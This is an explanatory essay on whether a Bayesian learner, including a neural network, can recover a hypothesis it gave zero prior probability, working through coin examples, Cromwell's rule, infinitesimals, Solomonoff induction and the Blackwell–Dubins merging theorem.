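# Whether a Learning System Can Recover a Hypothesis It Gave Zero Prior Probability

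## Priors, conditioning and zero probability

Bayesian inference is a way of revising beliefs by the rules of probability. A learner, whether a person or a computer program, starts with several hypotheses and gives each one a probability. When data come in, the learner shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the data likely and away from the others. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on it appeared after his death in the eighteenth century. Statisticians use it to analyse data, cognitive scientists use it to model perception, and many philosophers treat it as the standard account of how a rational person should respond to evidence.

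A well-known weakness of conditioning is that a hypothesis that starts with probability zero keeps probability zero, however strongly the evidence favours it. A learner that initially excluded the truth therefore seems to have excluded it permanently. Whether it has depends a good deal on what kind of zero it assigned and on what counts as recovering the hypothesis.

### Bayes' rule

Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, meaning the data the learner observes. The prior, P(H), is the probability the learner gives to H before seeing E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability that H gives to the data; the bar reads "given". The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of H once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects them:

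P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator P(E) is the overall probability of the data, calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the results. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors sum to one. A learner that adopts the posteriors as its new probabilities is conditioning on E.

The proof that zeros persist takes one line. If P(H) = 0 and P(E) is positive, then

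P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning as setting the probability of every possibility that contradicts the evidence to zero, then scaling up the remaining probabilities by a common factor. The scaling preserves the ratios between them. Neither step can raise a probability of zero, since zero times any factor is still zero.

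A hypothesis that starts with a positive probability can also fall to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that the posterior is zero whenever the prior or the likelihood is zero. A zero likelihood is the probabilistic version of falsification, in which the hypothesis ruled out something that then happened. For example, a single toss that lands tails reduces the probability that a coin has two heads to zero. The probability then stays at zero, because the posterior from one round of evidence is the prior for the next. A hypothesis with probability 1 is equally fixed, because its negation has probability 0.

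### A coin example

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and a learner gives these hypotheses priors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The learner tosses the coin 100 times and sees 70 heads and 30 tails. The likelihood of a particular sequence with those totals is the chance of heads to the power 70 times the chance of tails to the power 30. (Counting all the orders in which 70 heads could fall would multiply each likelihood by the same number, which then cancels.)

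| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.64 × 10⁻⁴² | 2.82 × 10⁻⁴² | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.89 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.94 × 10⁻³¹ | just under 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.95 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis that fits the data best has a posterior of zero because its prior was zero. Its likelihood is about 3,745 times that of the fair coin, yet the learner ends up almost certain that the coin is fair. The final column doesn't reveal the mistake, because the posteriors sum to one and the leading hypothesis has beaten its only rival with a nonzero prior by a factor of over a hundred billion.

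Now give 0.7 a prior of one in a million and split the rest evenly between the other two. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this easy to work out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the ratio of two hypotheses' posteriors equals the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. The prior odds of 0.7 against 0.5 are 0.000001 / 0.4999995, or about 0.000002. (The 0.3 hypothesis is by now too improbable to affect the sums.)

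- After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are 0.000002 × 3,745 ≈ 0.0075, which is a probability of 0.0075 / 1.0075 ≈ 0.0074.
- After 200 tosses with 140 heads, the odds are 0.000002 × 3,745² ≈ 28, which is a probability of 28 / 29 ≈ 0.97.

The two hypotheses become equally probable after around 160 tosses. A far smaller prior would only delay this. At 70% heads, each toss multiplies the odds by about 1.086 on average, so a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would need roughly 2,800 tosses. The number of tosses needed grows with the number of zeros after the decimal point, so it rises much more slowly than the prior shrinks.

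An exact zero is a probability of exactly 0, which no number of tosses can change. A practical zero is a positive probability too small to matter with the data, samples or training available. For example, a probability of one in a million is close to a practical zero with 100 tosses but no obstacle with 200. Similarly, if a program produces a certain answer one time in a billion, a million runs have about a one in a thousand chance of producing it even once.

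A computer can round a very small positive probability to zero. The usual format for storing numbers cannot hold a positive value much below 10⁻³²³, so a program that multiplies out the likelihood of 1,100 fair coin tosses gets exactly 0. Programmers avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

### Continuous priors, support and absolute continuity

A learner can easily give every hypothesis a positive probability when there are three of them, but not when there is a continuum. If the coin's chance of heads can be any number from 0 to 1, and the learner spreads its prior evenly, then the probability of any interval is its length. The chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.2, and between 0.49 and 0.51 with probability 0.02. The point 0.5 is inside every such interval, however narrow, so its probability must be smaller than every positive number, which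 makes it zero. A learner with this reasonable prior therefore gives probability zero to the claim that the coin is exactly fair.

An uneven prior still cannot give positive probability to every number between 0 and 1. At most ten values can have a probability of one tenth or more, at most a thousand can have one thousandth or more, and so on. All the values with positive probability can therefore be put in a single numbered list, but no such list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. Hájek (2003) proves more generally, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, that any ordinary probability measure over an uncountable set of possibilities leaves uncountably many subsets without positive probability.

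These zeros do much less harm than the one in the coin table. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the learner with the even prior raises its probability that the chance lies between 0.65 and 0.75 from 0.10 to about 0.73. It still gives probability zero to the chance being exactly 0.7, but its probability is concentrating around that value, which is enough for most purposes.

Whether zero prior probability does harm depends on whether the hypothesis is in the prior's support. For a discrete distribution, the support is the set of outcomes with positive probability, so the support of the first coin prior is 0.3 and 0.5. For a continuous distribution, it is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 has 0.7 in its support. A uniform prior from 0 to 0.6 does not, because the interval from 0.65 to 0.75 has probability zero. If a learner with this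 second prior keeps seeing 70% heads, its posterior will concentrate just below 0.6 and never put any probability above it.

A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to a distribution P if every event (set of outcomes) that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The definition concerns events rather than single points. Let P be the coin prior (0.5, 0.5, 0) and let Q give each hypothesis probability one third. Then Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, because P gives "the chance is 0.7" probability zero and Q does not. P is, however, absolutely continuous with respect to Q, because Q gives no hypothesis probability zero.

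Two distributions can have the same support and still fail this test. Suppose one learner spreads its prior for a coin's probability of heads evenly from 0 to 1, while another puts half its prior on exactly 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over the same range. Both priors have the whole range as their support, but the value 0.5 has probability zero under the first and one half under the second. Given enough tosses of a fair coin, the second learner can become nearly certain that the coin is exactly fair, while the first can become nearly certain only that it is close to fair.

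### When the evidence had probability zero

In all these cases, the zero probability was assigned to a hypothesis, and Bayes' rule still gave a posterior. Seventy heads in 100 tosses had a positive overall probability because it was possible under both the 0.3 and 0.5 hypotheses, so Bayes' rule did not involve dividing by zero. The excluded hypothesis had a posterior of 0 whatever the data were.

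Bayes' rule is undefined, and gives no posterior, when the learner assigned the evidence zero probability. This happens if a learner is certain that a coin has two heads and the coin lands tails. The two-heads hypothesis has likelihood zero and every other hypothesis has prior zero, so the numerator and denominator of the rule are both zero for every hypothesis.

Ordinary learning can give zero probability to something that turns out to be true. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of John, who is waiting for the result of a test for a rare disease. His prior for the disease is 0.025, and the test is right 95% of the time whether or not the patient has it. John reads the report as positive, conditions on that, and raises his probability to 19/58, about 0.33. Then he rereads it and finds that it says negative. His probability should drop to 1/742, but conditioning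 on "positive" gave "negative" probability zero, so he can't use the ordinary rule to condition on "negative".

Rescorla's remedy is a wider theory of conditional probability that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. Kolmogorov treated each piece of evidence as one of a family of possible findings. He required the probabilities given each finding, averaged over the whole family, to equal the learner's original probabilities. His method works in some cases that the ordinary rule cannot handle. For example, any exact value of an asteroid's velocity has prior probability zero because velocity is a continuous quantity, but an astronomer who learns the exact value can use Kolmogorov's method to raise its probability from 0 to 1.

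The averaging condition alone is too weak for John's case. "Negative" now has no weight in the average, so 1/742, one half and 0.9999 all satisfy the condition. Rescorla therefore adds another norm, Rigidity, which requires John to keep the conditional probabilities he had before he misread the report. Those give 1/742. This seems right, though it relies on John having once given "negative" a positive probability. Hájek argues, more radically, that conditional probability should be the basic notion, with unconditional probability defined from it. One of his reasons is that the probability of heads, given that the coin is fair, is plainly one half, even for a learner who gives "the coin is fair" probability zero.

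None of this helps the learner in the coin table. Where the evidence has positive probability, Kolmogorov's theory agrees with the ordinary rule, which assigns zero probability to a bias of 0.7. To do better, the learner would have to observe the coin's bias directly, which tosses never allow.

### Neural networks as learners

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the program repeatedly compares its outputs with examples and changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

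Such a network can learn through further training, which changes its weights, or through in-context learning, which doesn't. For in-context learning, a user puts a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the network continues the pattern with a new word.

Researchers infer an effective prior for a network of this kind, because nobody writes a prior into it and it holds no table of hypotheses to check for zeros. The effective prior is the one a Bayesian learner would need to behave as the network does. The final step of a language model normally gives every possible next word a positive probability, though some are small enough to be zero in practice. It is harder to determine whether the model gives anything like an exact zero to whole tasks or rules.

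Conditioning cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from exactly zero, and philosophers and statisticians have responded to this in several ways. Some follow Cromwell's rule and give every real possibility a positive prior, while others ask only that learners agree about which events are possible. Still others hold that a learner can predict well even if it gives the true hypothesis zero probability, or that it may rationally add a hypothesis later by some step other than conditioning.

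## The view that a zero is permanent and must be avoided in advance

The most direct way to avoid permanent zeros is never to assign zero probability to anything that could be true. The British statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A learner who follows the rule keeps probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic or arithmetic settles, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Lindley thought that even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese should get a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because a learner who gave it zero would still not believe it if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

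The best argument for the rule is that a learner loses almost nothing by following it. Moving one millionth of the prior to a new hypothesis changes no event's probability by more than one in a million, so it does little harm if the hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is true, the learner finds out after a delay (about 160 tosses in the coin example), whereas with a prior of zero it never would. The rule assumes that the learner has thought of the hypothesis, or has at least set aside some prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis.

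Philosophers usually discuss a more general principle, regularity, under which only impossible propositions get probability zero. Its requirements depend on what counts as possible. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a 2018 post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, leaves open whether the possibilities are logical, metaphysical or conceptual. For example, "Water is not H₂O" is logically possible, but many philosophers think it is metaphysically impossible. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (Bottazzi and Katz, 2025) lists Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny (1955), Abner Shimony (1955) and Robert Stalnaker among the early advocates of regularity.

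### The betting argument

Suppose a learner treats its probabilities as fair prices. If it gives a proposition probability 0.3, it will buy or sell for 30p a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true. If its probabilities break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens. For example, if it gives heads and tails probability 0.6 each, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for £1.20 and pay back £1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and call a learner coherent if nobody can make one against it.

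Ordinary coherence allows zeros. The priors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in the coin table obey all the rules of probability. But a learner with these priors puts no value on a ticket that pays £100 if the chance of heads is 0.7, so it is willing to give one away. It then loses £100 if the chance is 0.7 and breaks even otherwise. A Dutch book would guarantee a loss, and giving away the ticket doesn't, but it still looks like a bad deal because the learner can lose and cannot win.

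Strict coherence, the stronger standard that Kemeny and Shimony defended, rules out deals of this kind too. With finitely many possibilities, regularity is enough to satisfy it. Any set of fair bets has an expected net payoff of zero, so if every possibility has positive probability, a loss in one requires a gain in another. A possibility with probability zero adds nothing to the expected payoff, so the £100 loss needs no gain to balance it.

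In *Believing the Unbelievable*, the philosopher of physics John Earman objects that the learner who gives the ticket away thinks the probability of having to pay is zero, so the possible loss shouldn't worry it. An ordinary Dutch book reveals a conflict in the learner's preferences, because the learner finds each bet acceptable but would rather not make them all. Earman finds no comparable conflict in a learner who is coherent but not strictly coherent. This seems right to me as a point about betting, but Cromwell's rule doesn't need the betting argument, because its main support is what happens to the learner later, when the evidence comes in.

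### Too many possibilities

Regularity also faces a mathematical problem. In any collection of mutually exclusive alternatives, as with the coin's possible biases discussed earlier, at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more. So at most countably many can have positive probability, meaning no more than can fit in a single numbered list.

Earman gives the example of an infinitely sharp dart thrown at a board with a continuum of points. The dart will hit one of the points, but whatever probabilities the learner chooses, all but countably many points get zero. Earman argues that if "ought" implies "can", regularity cannot be a requirement of rationality here.

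A learner can still follow a weaker form of Cromwell's rule by spreading its prior over the whole board. Every region then has positive probability, and the learner can come to concentrate its probability around any point. Pruss (2021) argues similarly, in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, that infinite coin sequences and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that for the cases that do, scientists can choose an ordinary probability measure with "enough" regularity.

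### Regularity does not last

Even where a learner can start with no zeros, conditioning soon introduces them, because it rules out whatever contradicts the evidence. Once a regular learner becomes certain of F, it gives not-F probability zero, so it is no longer regular if not-F was possible.

Earman concludes from this that regularity cannot be a requirement on rational belief in general, since a learner who began rationally and updated rationally should have rational new probabilities. A defender of regularity could require it only at the start, or have the learner restore the missing probabilities after every update. But there are many ways to restore them, and regularity doesn't favour any one of them.

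How much a permanent zero matters depends on which proposition has it. After a coin lands heads, the learner gives zero to "it landed tails", but the hypothesis that the coin's bias is 0.3 keeps a positive probability because it allowed heads. Conditioning therefore preserves Cromwell's rule for hypotheses as long as each one gave the data some chance. Permanent zeros cause trouble when the evidence was wrong, as with John's misread medical report. A learner that keeps conditioning accumulates certainties and can never give one up, which Hansson (2023) calls the accumulation problem in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*.

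Earman adds that some zeros are desirable. In quantum mechanics, a particle prepared with its spin pointing up has exactly zero chance of being found pointing down along the same axis. If a physicist's probabilities should match the known chances, her probability for that result should also be zero.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Some defenders of regularity allow probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number is infinitesimal, but in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson constructed larger number systems, the hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and obey the same basic laws of arithmetic. Earman reports that Bernstein and Wattenberg used hyperreals in 1969 to give every point on the dartboard the same infinitesimal probability, while changing the ordinary probability of each region by at most an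 infinitesimal.

Pruss (2013), in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality*, proved that no single number system can do this for every problem. The argument goes roughly as follows:

- Choose a set of outcomes larger than the number system, and arrange the outcomes in an order (possibly one that continues past infinity).
- For each outcome, take the set of all the outcomes before it. Of any two such sets, the later one contains the earlier one and at least one more outcome.
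- Regularity gives the extra outcomes a positive probability, so the later set must be strictly more probable.
- All these sets therefore need different probabilities, and there aren't enough numbers to go round.

Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes regularity. He thinks numbers are tools for measuring, and that we should look at the events first and then choose numbers to suit them. We already do this when we count, using the natural numbers for finite collections and other numbers for infinite ones. For any set of outcomes, some hyperreal system is large enough for a regular probability measure, and that measure can differ by only an infinitesimal from any real-valued one the learner already had. I think this answers the objection about size, though Earman notes that the result covers only finite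 sums of probabilities, and that nobody has yet extended the method to quantum probabilities.

Timothy Williamson also argued from symmetry in 2007 that an infinite run of heads must have probability zero, even with hyperreals. A run of heads from the second toss onwards must be twice as probable, since it needs one fewer head. But it is also an infinite run of heads, so Williamson thinks it should have the same probability, and only zero equals twice itself. Bottazzi and Katz reply that this assumes the natural numbers are the right way to label the tosses. If the number of tosses is instead an infinite hyperreal number, removing one leaves a shorter run, which should be more probable.

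A harder question is which infinitesimal to use. Pruss has argued that one can rescale the infinitesimal parts of a learner's probabilities without changing anything that matters to its decisions. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, reply that his rescaled measures are all "external", meaning that Robinson's methods don't apply to them. But their 2025 paper shows that the usual assumptions about a fair spinner don't single out one model, with or without infinitesimals. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, objects that hyperreals differ in ways that people's degrees of belief don't.

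Infinitesimals have a more basic limitation for a learner that needs to recover from a mistake. Suppose the learner in the coin table gives a bias of 0.7 an infinitesimal prior, ε. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the odds of 0.7 against a fair coin are about 2ε × 3,745. These odds are still infinitesimal, and would be after any finite number of tosses, because an infinitesimal multiplied by an ordinary number is still infinitesimal. The hypothesis can recover only if the evidence had zero or infinitesimal probability under every rival with an ordinary prior. This happens when a learner is all but certain that a coin has two heads and the coin then lands tails. But if some of those rivals merely fit the data badly, an infinitesimal prior is no better than zero, and a prior of one in a million is far better than either.

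### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Another repair keeps the real numbers but starts from conditional probabilities, as Hájek recommends. Karl Popper worked out such a theory, and philosophers call its functions Popper functions. In the version Earman considers, P(E | F) has a value for every possible F, including those with probability zero. For each F, the values P(· | F) obey the ordinary rules of probability, and P(F | F) = 1. Also, if E implies F and F implies G, then P(E | G) = P(E | F) × P(F | G).

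With a Popper function, a learner can update on evidence that had probability zero. Suppose the prior for a coin's bias is uniform between 0 and 1, and a reliable source reveals that the bias is exactly 0.5 or exactly 0.6. The ordinary rule for conditional probability gives 0/0. A Popper function could already assign each value a probability given that evidence, such as one half.

Earman objects that this works only once. After learning F, the learner takes P(· | F) as its new probabilities. If it then learns something that contradicts F, it needs probabilities given both, and no possibility satisfies both. It has to choose a new Popper function, and many such functions usually fit its current probabilities. Earman considers it empty advice to tell the learner to choose one, because that amounts to choosing how to revise its beliefs, which was the original question. The learner could go back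 to its first function and use only the new evidence, much as John does, but then it needs a reason to think that the old evidence, rather than the new, was mistaken.

Popper functions do not help the learner in the coin table either, because they, like Kolmogorov's theory, give the same result as the ordinary rule when the evidence has positive probability.

Primitive conditional probabilities might at least separate the possible from the impossible. Suppose A is possible but has probability zero. Given that either A or a contradiction is true, A has probability 1 and the contradiction still has probability 0. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, examines such proposals from de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran. He agrees that they rank possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample in which they get another ranking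 wrong.

### Updating on uncertain evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that never becomes certain. The learner divides the possibilities into exclusive cases F₁, F₂ and so on, and experience changes the probabilities of those cases. Everything else follows from the old conditional probabilities:

P_new(E) = P(E | F₁) × P_new(F₁) + P(E | F₂) × P_new(F₂) + …

For example, suppose a learner assigns probability 1/3 to each of three possible biases toward heads: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It sees one toss in bad light and becomes 90% sure that the coin landed heads. The probability that the bias is 0.7 would be 7/15 given heads and 1/5 given tails, so the learner updates it to 0.9 × 7/15 + 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.44.

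If no case's probability ever reaches 0 or 1, anything that had a positive probability keeps a positive probability. A learner that starts out regular and updates only in this way therefore stays regular. But Jeffrey's rule cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, because the hypothesis also has probability zero given each case that had a positive probability, so every term in its sum is zero. If one of the cases had probability zero, the ordinary conditional probability that the formula uses is undefined.

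Earman thinks it is a virtue to allow for uncertain evidence but self-serving to require it. He jokes that a learner that requires uncertain evidence should make its observations by dim candlelight. A defender could reply that all evidence is uncertain, but Earman says this claim needs an argument. I find the claim more plausible than he does, since people misread test results in good light too. Still, treating every observation as doubtful makes reasoning harder, and Hansson points out that in science and daily life we take for granted many things that could turn out to be wrong.

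Hansson's own solution combines Jeffrey's rule with infinitesimals. On learning A, the learner leaves an infinitesimal probability on not-A and keeps the relative probabilities of everything within it, so it can reverse the change if it later learns not-A. After misreading his report, John would leave an infinitesimal probability on "negative", and on rereading it he would get back to within an infinitesimal of 1/742. Hansson offers this as a model of how beliefs change, and doesn't suggest that people have infinitesimal degrees of belief. His rule solves the accumulation problem for anything that began with a positive probability. If A began at exactly zero, the rule leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged.

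One could also combine Jeffrey's rule with Popper functions, so that cases with probability zero have conditional probabilities to put into the formula. Earman grants that this works the first time such a case comes up. After that, the learner must choose a new Popper function.

He objects that all these devices either postpone the problem or leave the learner to choose its new beliefs without guidance. He would rather accept zeros and look for a justified way to revise them. In his one clean example, a physicist gives probability zero to a quantum system passing a test for a particular pure state (a maximally specific description of the system), and it passes. If she now gives that result probability 1, and her probabilities add up in the standard way, the mathematics of quantum theory fixes all her other probabilities.

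Most cases aren't like this. Earman suggests that Bayesians might adopt a further principle, such as changing their beliefs as little as possible, look for different solutions to different problems, or let each person choose. But he warns that complete freedom would leave little reason to expect people who see the same evidence to agree eventually.

### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A learner would need such a rule less if its first prior were wide enough. The widest prior anyone has worked out in detail is Ray Solomonoff's, published in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the idea with a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and gives a probability for each next digit.

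A hypothesis here is a probability measure over such sequences. It is computable if some program can calculate the probability it gives to any finite string. This covers a coin with a bias of exactly 0.5 or 0.7, the binary digits of π, and any process that a computer could simulate, including one with random steps. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many of them, and countably many hypotheses can all have positive weight. The weights could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives the string x probability μᵢ(x), the learner's own probability for x is the mixture

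M(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

If any hypothesis in the mixture is true, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg derives this from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, a result about when two learners' forecasts come to agree.

He also gives a guarantee that doesn't assume any of the hypotheses is true. It uses log loss, the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability a forecast gave to the digit that appeared. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct forecast has a loss near zero. All the terms in the mixture are positive or zero, so M(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. At a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰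 the limit is 10,000 bits, so a weight that small could be a practical zero for a learner with little data.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run this learner. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction, and a simplified version of the argument applies to any computable predictor.

Suppose a program gives a probability for each possible next binary digit. We can build a sequence by running the program at every step and choosing the digit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. A computer can follow this recipe, so the sequence is computable. But the program never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern.

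Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, which is a tie, so the first digit is 0. The estimate then falls to 1/3, so the next digit is 1. That brings it back to 1/2, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 010101…, an easy pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

The program gives the first n digits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability of the whole sequence is exactly zero. Every computable prior assigns zero probability to some computable pattern, so a computer cannot fully follow Cromwell's rule even when the only hypotheses are patterns that computers can produce.

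So Solomonoff's mixture is not computable. Solomonoff and later Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by using a wider class of hypotheses, semi-measures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one because some programs stop producing digits. A computer can list all of these, and their mixture belongs to the same class. A computer can also approximate the mixture's probability for any string increasingly closely from below. But a forecast of the next digit is a ratio of two such probabilities, and approximations to the ratio can go down as well as up. They converge, but a computer cannot determine how close they are. If the learner uses a computable rule to decide when to stop and make its forecast, it is again a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

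Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. Some researchers treat Solomonoff's prior as an ideal for practical learners to approximate, which he thinks amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Any computable method approximates some version of the prior, because the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. He also doubts a popular argument that the prior justifies preferring simple hypotheses because it gives more weight to shorter programs. The guarantee of convergence comes from giving every hypothesis *some* weight, and it would hold for other weights too.

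### If the truth is uncomputable

Even a learner that could use the full mixture would assume that the world is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish as saying that nature, as far as he knows, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The mixture gives probability zero to each uncomputable sequence, so if the digits follow one, the mixture's total loss grows without limit.

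However, the loss may grow slowly. For example, a sequence might consist of 0s except at every thousandth digit, which comes from an uncomputable source. A simple program can predict 0 for the other digits and give 0 and 1 equal probability at every thousandth digit, for a loss of one bit per thousand digits. The mixture's total loss can exceed this program's by only a fixed amount. So the mixture never learns the whole pattern, but it predicts nearly all the digits well.

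In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) shows that no method, computable or not, can avoid failures like this. Suppose a method guesses each next digit of a sequence, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, the sequence is what the method would produce by feeding its own guesses back into itself. A finite starting string therefore determines each sequence on which the method succeeds, so there are only countably many of them. Since there are uncountably many sequences in total, the method fails on nearly all of them. If success only requires mistakes to become vanishingly rare, a method can succeed on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a meagre set, which is very small in a standard topological sense. Belot proves a similar result for methods that forecast probabilities.

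These results are about how many sequences there are, not how often a learner will meet the difficult ones. Most infinite sequences have no pattern that anyone could describe, and a learner that fails on those may still do well in a world with a good deal of order.

Belot also shows how to improve any method. Given a sequence that the method fails to learn, one can build a new learner that counts its own mistakes. It follows the old method when the count is even and predicts the missed sequence when the count is odd. Each mistake makes it switch, so if either predictor would eventually stop making mistakes, the new learner does too. It therefore learns the missed sequence and every sequence the old method learned. If the old method and the missed sequence are both computable, so is the new learner, and Putnam's construction then produces a computable sequence that the new learner cannot learn.

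## The view that agreement on what is possible is enough

Regularity requires a learner to rule nothing out, which no ordinary prior can do over an endless sequence of observations. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a weaker condition is enough. The learner can give probability zero to any event that the process producing the data also gives probability zero. For example, a learner that considers coin biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gives probability zero to every particular endless sequence of heads and tails, including the one it will see. This does no harm, because a coin with a bias of 0.7 also gives every particular sequence probability zero.

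### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over endless sequences of observations. After the first n observations, conditioning turns each of them into a forecast of everything still to come. Write dₙ for the total variation distance between the two forecasts. It is 0 if they are identical, and 1 if some future event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The event can concern the next toss, or infinitely many tosses, such as "70% of all tosses will land heads in the long run". The theorem is:

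If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

P's and Q's forecasts of the whole infinite future become equal in the limit, which is called strong merging. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes two ways to read this. If P and Q are the opinions of two people who see the same data, the people come to agree. If Q is the process that produces the data and P is the learner's opinion, the learner's forecasts become accurate.

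On the second reading, the learner must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, though it may also give some to impossible events. Suppose the coin's bias is 0.7 and the learner gives probability one third to each of the biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Every event then has at least a third as much probability under the learner's distribution P as under the true distribution Q, so anything with probability zero under P has probability zero under Q. The learner in the coin table fails the condition because it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of 70% heads, which the real coin produces with probability one.

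Absolute continuity in the other direction is not enough. Suppose a machine picks at random between two coins, one with a 50% chance of heads and one with a 70% chance, and the learner is certain that it picked the second. Everything the learner thinks possible really is possible, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and the learner is sure that its forecasts will be right. But half the time the machine picks the fair coin, and the learner keeps forecasting a 70% chance of heads forever.

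### Why the forecasts merge

The usual proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, gives the proof in detail. In outline:

1. Under P, the ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. Suppose the next toss lands heads with probability p under P and q under Q. Heads multiplies the ratio by q/p and tails multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the average multiplier under P is q + (1 − q) = 1.
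2. A martingale that never goes below zero settles down to a finite limit, Z, with P-probability one. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved this. Roughly, if the ratio kept swinging between two levels, a trader could profit by buying at the lower level and selling at the higher one, and nobody can expect to profit from a martingale.
3. The event that the ratio fails to settle has probability zero under P, so by absolute continuity it has probability zero under Q as well. Absolute continuity also makes Z an exact conversion factor: averaging Z over an event under P gives the event's probability under Q. The event "Z = 0" therefore has Q-probability zero, so the limit is positive.
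4. After n observations, Z/Zₙ converts P's forecast into Q's. It follows that dₙ is the expected size of the gap between Z and Zₙ, under P and given the data so far, divided by 2Zₙ.
5. The divisor settles down to a positive number, and the expected gap goes to zero because Zₙ approaches Z. So dₙ goes to zero.

In the last step, rare but enormous values of Z could keep the expected gap large, so the proof caps Z at a large number M and shows that the capped part contributes nothing in the limit. The remainder shrinks to zero as M grows.

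In the coin example, the coin has a bias of 0.7 and the learner gave this bias a prior of one in a million. Zₙ is the learner's posterior for 0.7 divided by its prior, so it starts at 1 and rises towards a million. The distance simplifies to one minus the posterior. It is still about 0.99 after 70 heads in 100 tosses, and about 0.03 after 140 heads in 200. If the prior had been exactly zero, Zₙ would have grown without limit and the distance would have stayed at 1.

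The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulated two learners, the first initially expecting heads 11% of the time and the second 89%, though both gave some probability to every range of biases. In 80 runs, with the coin's bias drawn from the first learner's prior, the average distance between the learners' beliefs was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement was slowest when the coin landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the second learner had given such coins a tiny prior probability.

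### Two observers who never move closer

Suppose one observer is certain that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and another is certain that it is fair. They watch the same tosses forever. Neither gives any probability to another hypothesis, so their forecasts for the next toss stay at 2/3 and 1/2. Their forecasts of the whole future are as far apart as possible, with dₙ = 1 at every step, because the first observer is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be two thirds and the second gives this probability zero.

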